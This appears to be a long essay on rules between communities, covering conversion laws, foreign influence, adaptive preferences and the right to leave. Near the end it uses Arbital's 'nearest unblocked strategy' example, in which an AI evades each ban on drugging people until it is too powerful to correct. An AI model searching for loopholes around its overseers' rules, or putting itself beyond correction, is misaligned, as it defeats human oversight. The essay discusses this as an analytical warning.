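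The European Court of Human Rights case *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998) concerned three Pentecostal air force officers who had tried to convert airmen and civilians. One airman said that one officer had started religious discussions with him about thirty times and another about fifty, and that at first they hid that they weren't Orthodox. The Court found no evidence of threats or inducements, but it accepted the convictions for approaching the airmen because a subordinate finds it hard to walk away from a superior's conversation, even if the superior doesn't mean to pressure him.

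The Court rejected the convictions for approaching civilians. One of them, Anastassia Zounara, whose marriage was breaking down, said in her statement that the officers told her that she and her children were possessed by the devil. The Court found no improper pressure and pointed out that she had eventually cut all ties with their church. That is weak evidence, since people also escape improper pressure. The Court can also be criticized for finding pressure too readily in the case of an airman named Kafkas, who testified that he had started the conversations himself and felt no pressure. It deferred to the Greek judges who had heard him and concluded that he must have felt constrained.

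Whether a preacher has power over a listener is still a useful test, because the enforcer can check it without examining anyone's mind. A rule could forbid people from trying to convert anyone whose wages, punishment, food or medical care they control. Community A could obey this rule by sending community B doctors who don't preach and preachers who have no power over anyone. Patients might still fear losing their treatment if they offended the preachers, so the rule would also have to guarantee treatment to anyone who sends the preachers away.

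### India's anti-conversion laws

India's constitution protects the right to "propagate" religion. In 1977 its Supreme Court held that this right covers explaining a religion's tenets but not converting another person, and it upheld two state laws against conversion by improper means. Thirteen states had such laws by November 2026, according to *Congress dilemma over Karnataka's anti-conversion Act* (Hirehalli, 2026). These laws usually forbid conversion by force, fraud or allurement, and many define those terms very broadly.

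One statute, reproduced in CourtBook's *Definitions*, counts a threat of divine displeasure as force and an offer of divine pleasure as allurement, so a preacher who warns of hell or promises heaven may be using force or allurement. It also defines fraud to include misrepresentation of any kind, so a judge may have to decide whether a promised miracle was a lie. Uttar Pradesh's 2021 Act lists gifts, jobs, free education at a reputed religious school and a "better lifestyle" as allurements.

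People often convert because they want a better life. In 1956 B. R. Ambedkar, who had chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, became a Buddhist together with several hundred thousand other people from castes that Hindus had treated as untouchable. He wanted them to escape the caste system. Under a broad reading of "better lifestyle", this would count as a mass conversion by allurement.

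Many of these laws also regulate the procedure. Chhattisgarh's 2026 law requires people to declare in advance that they intend to convert, and officials publish their names and religions online and on local notice boards, according to a petition described in Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court issues notice on plea against Chhattisgarh anti-conservation law*. Karnataka makes the accused prove that a conversion was lawful and lets certain people other than the convert complain. It also sets longer prison sentences when the convert is a woman, a minor or a member of certain disadvantaged castes and tribes.

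In *Rajendra Bihari Lal v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2025), the Supreme Court of India threw out five police cases accusing officials of a Christian university and others of mass conversion. One case began with a complaint by an officer of the Vishwa Hindu Parishad, a Hindu nationalist organisation. The judges said that letting strangers start such cases intrudes on individual freedom and invites frivolous complaints. But Uttar Pradesh had already amended its conversion law in 2024 to let anyone complain, as The Free Press Journal notes. The judges also called the law's declaration procedure very onerous, but they were not asked to decide whether the law was valid.

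The main challenge to the validity of these laws has been pending since 2020. The Supreme Court referred it to three judges in February 2026. The court added a challenge to Rajasthan's 2025 law in April, as Rediff's *Supreme Court agrees to hear plea against Rajasthan's anti-conversion law* (2026) reports, and one to Chhattisgarh's in October. It had not ruled on any of them by the end of October. People are still being jailed under the laws in the meantime. CSI-USA's *India's Supreme Court to review anti-conversion laws after 400 arrests in 2025* reports that over 400 Christians were arrested in 2025, though this is the advocacy group's own count.

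Defenders of these laws say the laws protect vulnerable people. A family that depends on a missionary's rice can hardly tell him to leave, and may profess beliefs it doesn't hold. It may also be too frightened to complain, which is a reason to let relatives complain on its behalf. Critics reply that the laws treat poor people and women as unable to choose a religion, and that publishing a convert's name invites her neighbours to stop her.

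These laws are a bad remedy for a real danger to poor families. Requiring missionaries to give rice to everyone, whatever they believe, would remove the pressure and leave people free to convert. Chhattisgarh's law also exempts "reversion" to an ancestral religion, according to the petition. Hungry people can be bribed to return to that religion just as easily as to leave it, so the exemption protects the older religion while leaving them open to bribery. B's council would probably want the same exemption.

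### Influence by governments

Some laws on foreign influence regulate the content of a government's speech, and others regulate how it is delivered. The League of Nations' broadcasting convention of 1936 mostly regulated content. Its members agreed to stop broadcasts that incited war against another member or incited people in another member's territory to acts against internal order or security. They also agreed to stop statements likely to damage international understanding that the broadcasters knew or should have known were false.

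Germany, Italy and Japan never joined, and the convention had no effective means of enforcement. An enforcer could provide one, but it would have to interpret "internal order". If B outlaws leaving its religion, an honest sermon from A incites people to break the law. The ban on false statements is easier to defend, except when the disputed statements are religious.

Australia's 2018 foreign interference offences are mainly about the methods people use to exert influence. A person commits the most serious offence by acting for or with a foreign government, or a body it controls, with the intention of influencing Australian politics or voters' choices. At least part of the conduct must also be covert or deceptive, or involve a threat of serious harm or a demand with menaces. In the first case to reach a jury, Di Sanh Duong had raised A$37,450 for a Melbourne hospital and arranged for a government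 minister to accept the cheque. Nobody objected to the donation itself, but the jury convicted him in December 2023 of preparing for foreign interference because it accepted that he was cultivating the minister on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party.

Britain's National Security Act 2023 similarly requires a link to a foreign power, an intended or risked effect such as interference with political decisions, and improper conduct. Coercion and misrepresentation both count as improper. Misrepresentation includes lying about one's identity or purpose and presenting true information in a misleading way. Coercion includes "undue spiritual pressure", so even a law about methods of influence may require a judge to decide when warnings about hell become undue pressure.

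Under either statute, A's government could openly invite everyone in B to convert, but it could not secretly pay a popular singer in B to praise A. This division is sensible and resembles the line that the International Court of Justice drew in the Nicaragua case between coercing a state and merely trying to influence it, but it leaves two gaps. First, B's own converts may be A's most effective missionaries, and if they act from conviction, without instructions or money from A, no foreign power is behind them. Second, a ban on covert influence would apply equally to the singer and to a woman in B who prints pamphlets against B's council and hides the fact that A paid for the paper because the council would jail her for it.

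The enforcer could require her to disclose the source of the money but not her name. Readers would then know that A had paid for the pamphlet, and the council would not know whom to arrest.

### Who decides what B hears

Under Alexander's rule in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, each community decides how much outside media it receives. This avoids most of these distinctions. It is also the only rule considered so far that stops honest persuasion, which B's elders may fear more than lies.

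The rule conflicts with a right that human rights law gives to individuals. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects the right to receive information without interference by public authority. If B's council refuses A's broadcasts on behalf of everyone, it decides for members who wanted to hear them. The Soviet Union, for example, jammed foreign radio stations for decades without its listeners' consent.

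The member's right doesn't settle everything either, because if one person in B wants A's loudspeakers in the square, her neighbours have to listen too. The council could control what reaches everybody in a shared place like the square, and each adult could control what reaches her alone, such as by letter or on a private screen.

One way to do this is contact on request, where A may not send B's members anything until one of them asks, and may then answer only that person. Brazil has followed a somewhat similar policy towards isolated Indigenous peoples since 1987. Officials generally leave them alone unless they seek contact or face a serious threat, partly because a common infection carried by a visitor could kill many of them. Contact on request would prevent A from flooding B with messages while still letting a curious member of B write to A.

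But she can ask about A only if she knows it exists. A request also becomes dangerous if her neighbours learn of it, just as converts in Chhattisgarh may be in danger when their names appear on a notice board. The enforcer would have to pass on her questions privately. It would also have to decide whether a single request lets A write to her every day for the rest of her life. A request could, for example, expire after a month unless she renews it.

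Requiring senders to identify themselves is a smaller restriction, and the enforcer can combine it with contact on request. It would have let Kyriakaki keep her door shut. It protects willing listeners less, since experiments suggest that labelling a message as AI-written hardly makes it less persuasive. Its main use is to let people refuse a whole class of visitors without first hearing them.

The third compromise is a neutral information point, such as the class about other communities that Alexander's UniGov gives every child. The class's list of communities always begins with UniGov's own capital, so even this friendly authority has given itself the most prominent place. Alexander describes the capital as an inoffensive option for people with nowhere particular in mind. The teacher is also supposed to present a basic "non-brainwashed" view of the world, which some islands will consider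 brainwashing.

An information point for adults could be more modest. It could hold a short description of each community written by that community, another written by people who have left, and figures checked by the enforcer, such as how many newcomers stay. The order could be random for each reader. B's council would still object, with some reason, that the presence of such a place invites members to leave. But without one, B's members could hardly know what they were refusing, and the council could not truthfully claim that they had all chosen to stay.

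### Conversion over centuries

Even under good rules, a small advantage in persuasion can end a community if it lasts long enough. Let p be the share of B's population that has adopted A's way of life, and suppose that p grows at the rate:

dp/dt = r·p(1 − p)

The factor p is there because converts do the persuading, and 1 − p because they need someone left to persuade. When converts are rare, their number grows by a fraction r each year. The equation implies that ln(p/(1 − p)) rises by r every year. This quantity is −ln(99) when p is 1 per cent and zero when p is 50 per cent, so the time between them is:

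t = ln(99)/r ≈ 4.6/r

A's way of life grows from 1 to 50 per cent of the population in about 460 years if r is 1 per cent a year, and in about 4,600 years if r is 0.1 per cent. In either case, going from 50 to 99 per cent takes the same time again. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that early Christianity grew by about 40 per cent a decade. That is an r of about 3.4 per cent, which would take a religion from 1 to 50 per cent in about 140 years.

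A needs to be only slightly more persuasive than B, because r is the difference between their conversion rates. If A's converts win people over at a rate of 1 per cent and B's faithful win them back at 0.9 per cent, r is 0.1 per cent. In a population of 100,000 with 1 per cent already converted, A would gain about one convert, net, in the first year. No single conversation would look suspicious, and little would change within any one generation.

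B may collapse well before everyone has converted. Suppose B again needs 600 of its 1,000 people for irrigation, and converts stop working on it. The canals fail once more than 40 per cent have converted, which takes about 420 years at r = 1 per cent.

The model crudely assumes that everybody mixes with everybody else, that everybody can be persuaded, and that r never changes. If 20 per cent of B's people would never convert, A's share stops at 80 per cent. Birth rates matter as much as preaching. If higher birth rates make the number of B's faithful grow one percentage point a year faster than the number of converts, this cancels an r of 1 per cent and p stays where it is. A's religion may also split into several new communities, as successful religions often do. Over thousands of years r could easily change sign. The calculation is a warning about what a steady advantage would do, and shouldn't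 be read as a forecast.

An enforcer that lasts for millennia would have time to see such a trend, and might want to stop it. It could cap conversions at, say, one in a thousand people a year. But once the cap was reached, it would have to stop sincere converts from leaving a religion they no longer believe in.

### Whether B has been wronged

Suppose community A's missionaries always say who they are, never lie and leave when asked, and after 900 years the last member of community B converts. Each convert chose freely, and nobody crossed a boundary without permission. On an individualist view, nobody has been wronged, because no one was entitled to other people's membership. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. Those who remain have lost a great deal, but the people who never joined did not wrong them.

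The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks this view leaves something out. In "The Politics of Recognition" (1992), he defends Quebec's efforts to preserve French, which include sending most children to French-language schools. These efforts aim to ensure that there will still be French speakers in the future, which protecting the choices of people alive today doesn't guarantee. Some goods also exist only when many people share them. For example, the last speaker of a language can't have a conversation in it, even if she is completely free to speak it.

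Jürgen Habermas replied that we can't conserve cultures as we conserve species. A culture survives because each generation finds reasons to continue it, and guaranteeing its survival would take away its members' freedom to reject it. Will Kymlicka takes a middle position in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He would protect a minority culture from the decisions of outsiders, for example when they buy up its land or outvote it, but would generally not let the group restrict its own members' freedom to preserve itself.

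Kymlicka's distinction works fairly well for B. The enforcer may stop A from buying B's fields or moving voters in, but may not stop a woman in B from changing her mind. Missionaries fall between these cases because they are outsiders who affect B only by influencing what insiders decide. If they use fair methods, it seems best to count the result as the insiders' decision, in which case B's disappearance would be a real loss but not a wrong.

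The people in B who do not convert may still have claims. Once most of B has converted, the majority could vote to close the last temple or sell the common land without any missionary breaking a rule. The enforcer could set aside enough land and water for a small group to carry on, however few they become, and keep their books and recordings after the last of them has gone. Families began to raise their children in Hebrew in the late nineteenth century, although it had not been an everyday mother tongue for well over a thousand years. They could do so because people had kept reading and writing it. The reserve would stop A's missionaries from making B's end permanent but would not restrict them in any other way.

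## Upbringing, adaptive preferences and the right to leave

People often ask whether a convert chose freely, and the same question applies to members who stay. Suppose a woman in B left school at thirteen, married at eighteen and needs her husband's permission to travel. She tells every visitor that she wouldn't change anything. B's council cites her as proof that B's members want to live as they do. A's preachers say she has merely learned to want what she can get.

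### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, called what the preachers suspected "adaptive preference formation", in which people adjust what they want to what they think they can have. In *Sour grapes* (1982), he starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He uses the idea to criticise utilitarianism, which in the versions he discusses judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. Such a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, who doesn't want them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't get them. In his book of the same name, published a year later, Elster adds that if people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them. An enforcer told to satisfy everyone's wants could then succeed by making sure that B's members never hoped for much.

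Elster objects to preferences that adapt to a person's limits without the person noticing, but not to deliberately coming to terms with those limits, which he calls character planning. But as Colburn (2011) points out in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, most preferences form unconsciously, including the wish to eat or sleep. Colburn proposes a narrower test, under which a preference is suspect if its explanation has to stay hidden from the person who has it. The fox, for example, could hardly keep believing that the grapes were sour if he admitted that he believed it only because they were out of reach.

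The enforcer could apply Colburn's test to the woman in B by telling her how she came to love her life. She might answer that of course her mother taught her to love it, just as mothers in A teach their daughters to love money. In that case her preference passes the test, because she still loves her life when she knows why she does.

In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey distinguishes several changes that critics of adaptive preferences tend to treat as one. A person may give up a hopeless desire because she will be happier without it, as the Stoics recommended, and Breakey thinks this is reasonable. She may instead come to believe, without evidence, that the thing was never worth having, as when someone who has never travelled says that travel is dull. She then resembles Aesop's fox, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Or she may conclude that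 her wishes don't matter to anyone. If she says that nobody should care what she wants, she probably learned this from people who benefit from it.

### Nussbaum and Khader

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum pays less attention to how a preference arose than to what the person has settled for. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes women in southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but did not complain until a government programme encouraged them to. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as living in good health, thinking critically about one's own life and owning property. A government that denies people these capabilities can't excuse itself by saying that they are content. But Nussbaum asks only that people have the capabilities, so someone who has enough food may still choose to fast.

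By this standard, the woman in B has too little schooling and freedom of movement, whatever she says about them. If she had enough of both and still stayed at home, Nussbaum would respect her choice. But to apply this standard, the enforcer would have to adopt a list of what matters in life, and B's elders would put obedience to God at the top of theirs.

The philosopher Serene Khader tries to leave more room for local views. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she treats a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and likely to change if the person examined it under better conditions. She wants outsiders to work out what flourishing requires by talking with the people concerned, and she doesn't think such preferences make people unfit to decide for themselves.

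The last of Khader's conditions requires a prediction that an aid worker has to guess at but a superintelligence might get right. Somebody still has to say which circumstances are better, and A's preachers and B's elders would each suggest life in their own community.

All these accounts also face the problem that every preference adapts to something. Breakey mentions Nussbaum's own example of children who wish they could fly and are better off once they give up the wish. A's merchants have also adapted to growing up without B's communal meals and hymns. They are sure that an evening in B would bore them, although none has ever spent one there. If outsiders may disregard any preference that has adapted to circumstances, they may disregard anyone's preferences. In May 1958, supporters of French rule in Algeria staged ceremonies in which Muslim women took off their veils, and presented this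 as the women's liberation.

Even a preference with a bad history can deserve respect. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult she loves the game, and taking it away would harm her. Breakey also discusses Donald Bruckner's proposal that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. This proposal has the same problem as the endorsement test for manipulation, because B also taught the woman how to reflect.

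The enforcer could avoid much of this dispute by treating adaptation as a reason to offer people more options, but never as a reason to overrule a refusal. It could offer the woman lessons and a ticket without deciding whether her contentment is genuine. If she turned them down, it would have to leave her alone.

### An open future

The woman's preferences began to form long before she could refuse anything. In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), Joel Feinberg argued that children hold some rights in trust, which they can't exercise until they are older but adults can violate before then. A baby can't walk yet, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her right to walk later. Feinberg thought an education that prepares a child for only one way of life similarly takes options from the adult she will become.

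He applied this to *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a case about the Amish, a Christian group who usually take their children out of school at about fourteen. Johnson-Weiner's *Yoder in the 21st Century* recounts how the school board in New Glarus, Wisconsin, charged three Amish fathers in 1968 with breaking a state law that required school attendance until sixteen. The US Supreme Court ruled for the fathers because it thought that high school would pull the children away from their community during adolescence, and that Amish training in farm and household work prepared them well enough for adult life. Justice Douglas dissented in part because only one of the children had testified. He wrote that another child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut.

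Feinberg's argument counts against the ruling less than it might seem to, because he conceded that ten years of school qualify a child for few more careers than eight. The two years in dispute would therefore not have given the children a much more open future.

In 2003 the philosopher Claudia Mills objected to the idea of keeping a child's future open. A child who practises the violin for four hours a day has no time to become a gymnast, and one who tries each for an hour a week will master neither. Parents who let their daughter choose a religion when she grows up deprive her of a religious childhood.

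The rarity of conversion to the Amish supports Mills. According to Amish America's *Study*, Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff searched directories covering about 90 per cent of the Amish in North America and found only 154 people who had converted in roughly a century, many of whom later left. About 15 per cent of people born Amish leave, so an ordinary American childhood may close off Amish life more firmly than an Amish childhood closes off other ways of life. However, most Americans have never wanted to join the Amish, and they have many other ways to live.

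The right Feinberg proposes is too demanding if it means keeping every option open. A more modest version would require only that no child grow up unable to live outside B.

Parents and communities also have claims. The political theorist William Galston defends expressive liberty, the freedom to live by one's deepest beliefs about what gives life value. For many believers, passing those beliefs on to their children is a large part of living by them. Somebody's beliefs will shape a small child, and if her parents' don't, those of the enforcer's teachers may. But a parent's freedom to live by his own beliefs doesn't obviously entitle him to decide how his daughter will live as an adult.

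### Mahmoud and the yeshivas

The US Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) strengthened parents' legal position. The school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. It at first let parents withdraw their children from these lessons, but stopped within a year, saying that too many were asking. The Court held, six to three, that the parents who had sued were entitled to advance notice and an opt-out while their case continued.

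Relying on Yoder, the Court held that the government burdens parents' religious freedom when it makes their children attend lessons that pose "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs the parents want to pass on. Whether a lesson poses such a threat depends partly on the children's age and on whether the teacher is neutral or presses them to conform. The school board argued that the books merely exposed children to ideas, but the Court replied that exposure was not the test and that the board had done more than expose them anyway. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that exposing children to ideas their parents reject doesn't burden anyone's religion.

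The children in Mahmoud would miss only a few lessons at an ordinary school, whereas disputes about closed communities concern a child's whole schooling. New York requires private schools to provide an education substantially equivalent to that of local public schools. In 2015, former students complained that some schools for Hasidic boys taught little English or mathematics, and almost none after the age of thirteen. Defenders of the schools answer that years of studying the Talmud teach boys to read closely and argue well. In June 2025 the state's highest court upheld regulations for enforcing the requirement, but the legislature had already given schools easier ways to meet it and years more to do so.

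Yohanan and Shifra Lowen, who left a Hasidic community near Montreal, sued Quebec for failing to ensure they got the education they needed to live outside it. In 2020 a judge declined to issue the declaration they wanted, partly because the province had since changed its law. The Lowens' experience shows why Yoder is a poor guide for other groups. An Amish carpenter who leaves can sell his skills almost anywhere, unlike a man who has studied only religious texts in a language that few employers speak.

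### Staying as a sign of consent

When children in B grow up and don't leave, B's council may say that they have agreed to its rules. David Hume ridiculed a similar argument about governments in 1748. He argued that a poor peasant has no real choice about leaving his country, because he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would drown if he left. Staying aboard doesn't show that the man accepts the captain's authority.

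Kukathas thinks the freedom to leave is enough. In his archipelago, a community may not stop its members from leaving, but it owes them no help in doing so. He separates the freedom to leave from how much a person would lose by leaving, so a man who would lose his family and his living is still free to go. He worries most that an authority with the power to reduce these losses would use it to reshape communities it disliked.

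According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he makes a similar complaint about Nozick's minimal state. Once a state protects the right to leave, it has to decide how easy leaving should be, and may do so in its own interests. The article replies that Nozick was describing an ideal state, so the failings of real ones don't count against him, but this doesn't help people who have to build an enforcer.

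In "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002), Susan Moller Okin answered Kukathas by arguing that the members who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger and learn from childhood that a good woman obeys. The woman in B has no money of her own and would probably lose her children if she left. Her brother has a trade and visits A's market every month, so the same legal right to leave is far more useful to him. The council also has more reason to listen to his complaints, because it knows he might leave.

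Okin seems right about the woman, so staying is very weak evidence of consent. Kukathas's worry about the enforcer remains, but it is a reason to define the right to leave narrowly, since a right that only the brother can use does little for the people it should protect.

### What retention figures can show

The best-known figures on how many people leave a strict community are for the Amish. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish live in North America and that at least 85 per cent of their children join the church as young adults. The Amish baptise only people old enough to decide, so everyone who joins has made a choice.

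The Amish have also become less likely to leave. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, studied a settlement in north-east Ohio. About 30 per cent of those born there between 1928 and 1937 had left, compared with about 5 per cent for 1958 to 1967. Over the same period, many Amish men moved from farming to factory and construction work, where they met more outsiders, so ignorance of the outside world is unlikely to explain the decline.

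Yoder can't explain most of the fall in the proportion of men who left, because that proportion had already dropped from 33 to 13 per cent in the groups born before 1958. The youngest group may still have had less schooling to take elsewhere, since people born in 1958 turned fourteen in the year of the ruling.

Stricter groups keep more of their children. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* reports that in Ohio in 2005 the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97 per cent, the Old Order 86 per cent and the less conservative New Order 60 per cent. Strictness may inspire devotion, but the sociologist Donald Kraybill suggests another explanation in MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*: a restricted life can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. He adds that children of progressive families need to change little to join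 similar churches that allow cars.

The penalty for leaving also changes with age. Greksa and Korbin explain that someone who never joins the church loses some contact and support, while someone who joins and then leaves faces excommunication and shunning, and often loses all contact with her family. The penalty is therefore smallest in late adolescence, before joining the church. If few people leave at forty, we can infer little about how many would like to.

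The same study has mixed evidence on Okin's claim. Men and women left the Ohio settlement at about the same rate, but Greksa and Korbin cite research on an Indiana settlement where men were about twice as likely to leave. They also found that a later child left in 60 per cent of families whose first-born had left, compared with 15 per cent of families whose first-born had stayed. An older sibling who has left may make leaving easier by offering advice and a place to stay, but the siblings may also have been reacting to the same unhappy home.

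A retention rate alone does not show why people stay. If 85 of 100 young people remain in B, all 85 may love it, or 30 of them may want to leave but be afraid to. The enforcer could learn more by offering half of B's young adults, chosen at random, a year's living expenses elsewhere. If 15 per cent of each half left, lack of money was probably not what kept the others in B. If 45 per cent of those with the offer left, but only 15 per cent of those without it, lack of money probably was a reason for staying, though B's council would call the offer an inducement.

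### What a right to leave needs

For the right to be worth as much to the woman as to her brother, the enforcer would have to guarantee her:

- knowledge that she may leave, where she could live and whom to ask;
- basic skills, including reading, arithmetic and a language that people outside B speak;
- enough money to live on until she can earn;
- a place that must admit her;
- safety from reprisals, for herself and for the people she leaves behind.

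The enforcer can provide some of these after she leaves. If it gave everyone who left free schooling, it could demand less of B's own schools, because a woman of thirty can still learn bookkeeping. It couldn't postpone everything, since someone who can't read or speak to outsiders may never dare to leave.

Providing money for people who leave is harder when a community owns everything in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite colony in Manitoba had expelled members who joined another church. They asked for a share of its property, but the Supreme Court of Canada refused because they had agreed to rules under which no member owned a share. Giving a share to everyone who leaves would be kinder to them, but it would also help A. If 400 of B's 1,000 members left with four-tenths of its wealth, B might have to sell land to pay them, and A could buy it. A fixed grant from a fund that all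 communities pay into would avoid this.

She also needs somewhere to go other than A. If only A will admit people from B, leaving B means joining A on whatever terms A's preachers set. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, Alexander solves this by having UniGov's capital admit anyone who wants to live there.

Alexander also forbids communities from threatening a leaver's family or using "the slightest amount of coercion" to keep her. He doesn't say whether shunning counts. Shunning can hurt more than a fine, but banning it would force people to spend time with someone they want to avoid. The enforcer could let people end friendships with the leaver but protect her property, her relatives' jobs and her contact with her children. Children matter most, because few mothers will leave without them. In *Weisberger v. Weisberger* (2017), a New York appeals court returned custody to a mother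 who had left Hasidic life. A lower court had given her children to their father, largely because she no longer followed the religious rules in the parents' divorce agreement.

### Alexander's class and embassies

Alexander saw that an embassy and a free ticket would not help every child. An abused child may not know she can escape, may think she is evil, or may feel that leaving would betray her family. His compulsory class is meant to help such children, and it tells every child how to find the nearest UniGov representative.

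His embassies have no minimum age, and a daughter may leave as soon as she decides to. A nine-year-old could therefore be on another island the day after a minor argument with her parents. The enforcer could offer a private conversation and a safe place to sleep to any child who came to an embassy, but allow passage to another island only for older children and those in danger at home.

B's elders will say that the class is a form of conversion, and they are partly right. A teacher who describes B as one of forty places to live contradicts a faith whose members believe they may not choose another, even if everything she says is accurate. She also represents the most powerful body in the world, and the children can't walk out. Under Mahmoud, parents would have a reasonable case for withdrawing them. But an opt-out would defeat the purpose of the class, because the parents most likely to use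 it are those whose children most need to know about the embassy.

The enforcer therefore can't honestly call the class neutral, but it can defend the class as a condition of letting B run its own affairs. B's council can't claim that its members agree to its rules if they never learned they could leave. This defence is stronger when the class is limited in scope. The teacher could cover the right to leave, how to reach an embassy, and short descriptions that the communities write themselves, and say nothing about how to live. The class could begin at twelve instead of five, and parents could read the materials first. A would probably ask for longer classes and offer to help write them.

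B's council may still fear that even a small class would slowly finish B off. Whether it would depends on births as well as on persuasion. Cory Anderson told Penn State that the average Amish woman has 6.1 children. If 85 per cent of them stay, and we ignore converts and early deaths, each generation is about 2.6 times as large as the one before:

6.1 × 0.85 / 2 ≈ 2.6

The Amish would keep growing as long as at least about a third of their children stayed, so they could survive a class that persuaded many to leave. If B's women have two children each and the same 85 per cent stay, each generation is 15 per cent smaller than the last, and B loses half its people in a little over four generations. B would need every child to stay to keep its numbers up without converts or larger families.

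## How communities could work around a fixed set of rules

Suppose the enforcer's makers have settled all these definitions, but A still wants B's land and people. A's leaders will read the rules and choose the best plan that the rules don't forbid.

Writers on AI safety call this choice the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As its programmers make it smarter, it considers giving people heroin. When they penalise heroin, it plans to use cocaine, and when they penalise every drug on the government's list, it starts designing one that isn't listed. They forbid it to drug anyone by force, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, and then to pay people to do it. After further bans, it plans an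 advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers penalise that too, and the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates, it is too powerful for anyone to change its goal.

Suppose the AI values giving people heroin at 90, cocaine at 88 and jokes at 10. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin to −10, but the AI then switches to cocaine. It will tell jokes only after the programmers have blocked every option worth more than 10. Its good behaviour between bans is weak evidence that they have blocked them all, because it may not have thought of the next option yet.

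Arbital expects the problem under three conditions:

- The agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, so closing one route sends it to another.
- The options are too varied for anyone to check them all. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square does the same job. Nobody can be certain of this with drugs.
- Nobody can state exactly what they value. Chess programmers can define checkmate, so they don't need an endless list of forbidden moves.

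Community A can act toward community B in many ways, and the disputes about harm and manipulation show that nobody can state exactly what B is entitled to keep. It is less certain that A will look for ways around the rules. Unlike a machine with a single goal, A is made up of people, many of whom might be ashamed to evade a rule they had agreed to. But a few paid lawyers can do the searching, and over the centuries the communities that employ them will tend to be the ones that grow.

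### A's next moves

If the rules begin with a ban on invasion, A and the makers might respond to each other as follows:

1. A arms a faction in B that favours union with A. The makers forbid anyone to supply weapons across a border. B's shepherds can no longer buy rifles to keep wolves off their sheep, and B's council can't buy any for its defence.
2. A sends no more weapons, but buys every farm in B that comes up for sale. The makers restrict ownership of land to a community's own members. An old farmer in B whose only willing buyer lives in A now can't sell his farm and retire.
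3. A pays several hundred of its citizens to join B, rent rooms there and vote for a merger. The makers ban payments to anyone for moving to another community. This also stops a hospital in B from paying a new doctor's removal costs and, if the makers word it carelessly, ends the enforcer's own grants to people who leave.
4. A keeps its citizens at home and broadcasts to B day and night. The makers allow only contact on request, which stops the broadcasts but also a warning that a dam in A is about to burst.
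5. A waits for invitations. It trains excellent teachers who will work for very little, and makes AI companions for lonely people, and B's schools and pensioners ask for both. To stop B's children from growing up fond of A, the makers would have to forbid anyone with ties to A to teach or befriend them. That would end a friendship between two children on opposite banks of a river.

The amendments have done some good, since an invasion would have killed people, while A's teachers kill nobody and may teach well. If the makers only wanted to prevent bloodshed, they could have stopped after banning the weapons. But if they wanted B to survive as a separate community, the teachers may be as great a threat as the army was. A ban on invasion serves both purposes, so its wording doesn't show which one the makers had in mind.

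Together the amendments also do harm that none of them does alone. A woman in B who wants to leave can no longer hear A's broadcasts, meet its teachers or accept help with the cost of moving. B's council has its own reasons for wanting her to stay, so it may report every loophole it can find.

A also keeps whatever it gained before each amendment, unless the makers undo it. Suppose each loophole lets A take 5 per cent of B's remaining land before the makers close it. After fourteen loopholes, B has less than half its land:

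0.95^14 ≈ 0.49

Reversing these gains would remove much of A's reason to search. But some of the settlers may have had children in B by then, and many of the settlers broke no rule that existed when they moved.

### Salami tactics

Community A may not need a new kind of move if the rules ignore small ones. In the late 1940s the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi said he had beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon one part of their own party after another, "cutting them off like slices of salami". Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, uses the term for states that expand through repeated small gains, presenting each as an accomplished fact, to avoid a major war.

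In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling compares this to a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

Suppose the enforcer ignores purchases of less than 1 per cent of B's land a year, so that ordinary families can buy farms. If A buys 0.9 per cent every year, it owns half of B after 56 years. A rule limited to "manifest" violations, like the one in the Kampala amendments, would leave a similar gap.

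The political scientist James Fearon modelled two states whose current territory determines their odds of winning a future war. In each period one state chooses how to divide the territory, and the other must accept or fight. The outcome looks like salami tactics, because a small loss may not be worth a war but leaves the loser weaker when facing the next demand.

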